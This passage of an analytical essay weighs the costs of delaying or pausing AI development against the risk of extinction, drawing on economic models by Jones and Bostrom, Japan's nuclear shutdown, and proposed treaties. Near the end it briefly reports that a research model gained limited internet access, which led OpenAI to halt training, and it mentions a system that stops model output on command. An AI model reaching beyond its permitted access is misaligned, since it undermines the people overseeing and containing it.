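When θ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk, because utility has a ceiling and Americans are already near it. Jones sets the ceiling using the value people place on their lives, which implies that Americans have about 86% of the greatest possible utility. Growiec and Prettner calculate that Americans have almost all of it, so their planner is far more cautious, accepting only a 0.001% risk when θ is 2.

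Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than greater wealth does. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, and the 1% death rate has the same effect, so a constant stream of good years is worth 1/0.02, or 50, good years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67. A 25% risk of losing those 67 years would cancel the gain, whatever the value of θ. Faster growth accounts for the rest of the acceptable risk.

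Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI also lengthens lives. When θ is 2 and AI brings unlimited wealth, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, because extinction would destroy more that people care about. If AI also halves the death rate, the lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. The 91% figure is hard to take seriously as advice, since it depends on a small change in the death rate continuing to bring benefits into the very distant future.

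### Pricing a delay

Jones compares using AI now with never using it, so his figures measure the loss from a permanent ban. The same formula can measure the loss from a delay. The table shows the risk of extinction that would do as much harm as each restriction, assuming that θ is 2 and that AI is perfectly safe.

| Restriction | If AI brings 10% growth | If AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
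| One-year delay | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Ten-year delay | 1.6% | 5.8% |
| Thirty-year delay | 3.4% | 14% |
| Permanent ban | 4.9% | 29% |

By this estimate, if slowing or stopping AI proves needless, a year's delay would be a small but real loss, but a permanent ban could itself be a disaster. The figures in the right-hand column probably overstate the harm of short delays, because they are calculated as if death rates would halve as soon as AI arrives, with no time needed for trials or for hospitals to adopt new treatments.

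Jones leaves out safety research, which could make waiting worthwhile by lowering the risk. He also treats extinction as no worse than the same expected number of separate deaths, so people who think extinction is worse should accept less risk than the levels in his tables.

### Astronomical waste

Bostrom had earlier described a far larger loss from delay, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), and argued that it hardly matters. He imagined that humanity could one day settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10¹³ stars. If each star supported 10 billion people, 10²³ people could live there at a time, so every second's delay in settling it would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives.

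Bostrom argues that a utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible should accept long delays in technology if they lower the risk of extinction. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny fraction of what the future could hold, whereas extinction loses all of it. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one ten-millionth of a percentage point.

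The argument for delay works only if the delay eventually ends. Bostrom counts anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, and that would include a permanent ban on the technology needed to fulfil that potential. The argument also relies on astronomical numbers of future people, which make expected-value reasoning easy to abuse.

Bostrom's conclusion changes for people who care only about those who are already alive or will exist anyway. They have to balance the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people die of old age before the benefits arrive.

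### The best time for people now alive

Bostrom returned to this second group in 2026. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and objects to comparing it to Russian roulette. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a superintelligence under human control would cure ageing and raise this to about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

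These figures compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom also models waiting for safer AI, where the best delay depends on how fast safety research progresses. If the risk starts at 20% and research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, launching at once is best because people gain too little by waiting. If research removes 10% a year, the best delay is eight months, and if it removes half, the best delay is 2.6 years. Very rapid progress shortens the delay again, because the safety work is soon done.

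He expects progress to be fastest just after someone has built a system capable of superintelligence but before anyone deploys it, because researchers can then test the system itself. He advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving quickly towards that system and then perhaps pausing for some months or a few years.

### A worked example

Bostrom's formula also tells us how much risk a delay must remove to be worth its cost. Let p₀ be the risk now and p₁ the risk after the delay. S is the share of people now alive who survive the delay, and Y is the average time they live during it. The delay breaks even when

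(1 − p₀) × 1,400 = Y + S × (1 − p₁) × 1,400.

If the risk now is 20%, the left-hand side is 1,120 years. Bostrom uses a death rate of 2.5% a year (1/40 years), so for a one-year delay S is about 97.5% and Y is about 1. Solving for p₁ gives 18%, so a year's delay must remove two percentage points of risk to break even.

But a death rate of 2.5% means about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. People have about 40 years left on average, but most are young or middle-aged and very unlikely to die next year. The actual rate is about 0.75%, and it will rise slowly as people now alive age. At that rate, a year's delay has to remove only half a percentage point of risk.

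| Delay, if the risk starts at 20% | Reduction needed at Bostrom's death rate | Reduction needed at the actual death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 points | 0.5 points |
| 5 years | 10 points | 3 points |
| 10 years | Not worth it even if all the risk disappears | 6 points |

This correction weakens the case for hurrying. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best delay rises from eight months to roughly nine years. In the first year, waiting lowers the risk by two percentage points and does harm equivalent to about half a point. The benefit and harm of waiting become equal only when the risk has fallen to about 7%.

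Delay also harms some people more than others. Someone with a 10% chance of dying in the coming year should want a one-year delay only if it reduces AI risk by about nine percentage points. A healthy 20-year-old, whose chance of dying is below 0.1%, loses almost nothing by waiting. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier AI launch, and that a government that gives extra weight to the worst off should hurry more. But many old people would accept a worse chance of survival to protect their grandchildren.

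Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of his model. Anyone who gives them even a little weight will want longer delays than the model implies. He also points out that if medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence, much longer delays would be acceptable. If age-related decline were about to fall by 90%, a 50-year delay would carry no more risk of death than a ten-year delay does now.

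### Japan's nuclear shutdown

Those estimates all concern a technology that doesn't exist yet. Critics often cite Japan as an example of precaution that has already led to deaths. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan shut down its other reactors one by one and burned more imported fossil fuel instead. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied the effects in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019).

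Electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions, so people used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. Neidell and his colleagues estimated that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. The evacuation after the accident had led to about 1,230 deaths, and other researchers projected about 130 later deaths from radiation. On these figures, the shutdown caused more deaths than the accident did.

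The study is good evidence that precaution can cause deaths that people overlook. It doesn't prove that the shutdown was a mistake. Closing the other reactors could not undo the accident, so the deaths should be compared with the harm from further accidents that the shutdown might have prevented, which the study doesn't estimate. The study also leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution, and counting them would make the shutdown look worse. The government could have avoided some of the deaths by helping poor households pay for heating, so part of the blame belongs to how it carried out the policy.

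Japan also took away electricity that people already relied on to keep warm, whereas a limit on training new AI models would withhold something people don't have yet. A closer parallel would be an order to switch off models that hospitals had come to depend on, which would become more dangerous every year as more hospitals adopted them.

### Counting false alarms

One striking case can't show how often precaution is needless. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), a chapter in a European Environment Agency report, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had described as over-regulation of a danger that turned out not to exist. They concluded that only four were false alarms. In most of the others, the danger was real, scientists were still arguing about it, or governments had never regulated it.

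One of the four was the American response to swine flu in 1976. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came, and the vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, for every 100,000 people who received it.

The count helps correct lists of supposed regulatory blunders, many of which repeat the same few stories. But the figure of 4 false alarms in 88 cases can't be generalized to all precautions, because the cases came from critics' complaints rather than a random sample of regulations. Other researchers might also have classified the cases differently. The study doesn't count a regulation as a false alarm if the danger was real, even if the regulation's burdens outweigh the harm it prevents. It also leaves out inventions that nobody pursued because of a rule, which would be the main loss from restricting AI.

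We would learn little about AI from even a perfect count of regulatory mistakes, because the harm each one does also matters. Needlessly banning a cure for cancer does far more harm than needlessly labeling an artificial sweetener.

### Grace's asymmetry

In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), the AI researcher Katja Grace writes that stopping dangerous AI soon is far more important than avoiding too much restriction, and calls the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" compared with those of under-regulation. She adds that when governments get a rule wrong, AI usually slows down more than they intended, which is still the less harmful mistake.

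Comparing the possible death tolls strongly supports this argument. Suppose a one-year pause proves needless, and 6 million people die whom AI would have saved. That would be a terrible loss, but extinction would kill more than 8 billion people, over 1,300 times as many. The survivors of a needless pause would also still get AI's cures, a year late. Even if AI would have prevented every death in the world from its first day, a year's needless delay would lead to less than 1% as many deaths as extinction.

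The comparison still has to include probabilities. If the risk of extinction is 10% and a year's pause reduces it by a tenth, the pause saves 82 million lives in expectation, far more than the 6 million lost because of the delay. If the risk is 1% and the pause again reduces it by a tenth, it saves about 8 million, which is close to the number lost. If the pause reduces that 1% risk by only a hundredth, it saves about 800,000, less than a seventh of the number lost. Grace is right about the stakes, but over-regulation is a minor worry only if the risk is fairly high and the pause meaningfully reduces it.

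Her claim about badly designed rules is more doubtful. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire, and several of them would increase the danger instead of just slowing AI down. Work might move to less scrupulous developers. An exemption for national security might shift it into military programmes with less oversight. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI might leap ahead when the pause ended, leaving people less time to adapt than they would have had with steady progress. A premature pause might also convince the public that the warnings were false, making a later pause harder to arrange.

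### Would a pause end?

The asymmetry between delay and catastrophe is weaker if a temporary pause becomes permanent. Grace thinks this is unlikely, and compares people who fear it to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames in case they never get warm again. She argues that people won't forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters say, and she sees no reason to trust today's society more than a later one to decide whether to build it.

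AI funding has recovered from earlier slumps, and investors would have a much better product to return to after a pause, which weakens Wolajacy's worry that they might stay away. A stronger concern is that governments may put off restarting indefinitely. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who stands at the edge of cold water and keeps deciding to wait another minute. When a pause is due to end, the danger is immediate and most of the benefits are years away, so officials may extend it, then extend it again for the same reason. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but an effective worldwide ban would remove that competition.

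Some pauses end quickly, and others last for years. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met in California the following February and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan did not restart a reactor under its new safety standards until August 2015, and most of the 54 reactors it had before the accident have never restarted. The biologists wanted to get back to work and largely controlled the decision themselves, while Japan's power companies needed the approval of regulators, local politicians and sometimes judges. A pause in AI that needed many governments' consent to end would be more like Japan's.

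In Jones's model, if θ is 2, a permanent ban does as much harm as a 4.9% risk of extinction, or 29% if AI would also halve the death rate. A 10% chance that a pause becomes permanent therefore does as much harm as a 0.5% or 2.9% risk of extinction, in addition to the harm of the pause itself. For someone who accepts the argument of *Astronomical Waste*, a permanent ban could be nearly as bad as extinction, in which case the added harm is close to that of a 10% risk of extinction. People who care most about the distant future thus have the strongest reason to ensure that a pause can end.

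If a pause had an expiry date, its supporters would have to make their case again at each renewal. But a political quarrel might also cause the pause to lapse before anyone had made AI safe.

### From days to decades

Measures called a "pause" differ greatly in how much they sacrifice. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) that on 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), such training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

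Together the two pauses lasted 25 days, so they can hardly have delayed OpenAI's progress by more than that. They delayed the world's progress by less, since other companies could continue. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive, at least when the leading company gives up some of its lead to take extra precautions. It needs no new enforcement agency, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But the leading companies are only a few months apart, so such a pause can't provide much extra time.

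The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is at the other extreme. It would prevent the creation of superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which they say could take decades. The United States and China would lead it and try to bring in every other country. Its main restrictions are:

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53.
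- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody could keep more than 16 advanced AI chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Research that brings superintelligence closer, or that would make the treaty harder to verify, would be illegal.

Under the treaty, people could go on using existing AI, which would preserve many everyday benefits, but a new model could use only about a quarter of the computing used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would forgo useful abilities, give up America's lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create some risk of authoritarian rule. Intelligence agencies would search for hidden chips, and officials would interview researchers to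 find out what they were working on.

Scher and colleagues think these harms are justified because even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and governments take strict precautions against much smaller risks, such as those from nuclear power. In the table of delays, a 30-year halt does as much harm as a 3.4% risk of extinction if AI would bring only faster growth, so it would be justified if it removed all of a 10% risk. If AI would also halve the death rate, the halt does as much harm as a 14% risk, and removing a 10% risk would not justify it. Most of the difference comes from medicine, so the treaty would do much less harm if researchers could keep improving AI for drug discovery. That would only work if inspectors could tell a specialised medical model from a step towards superintelligence.
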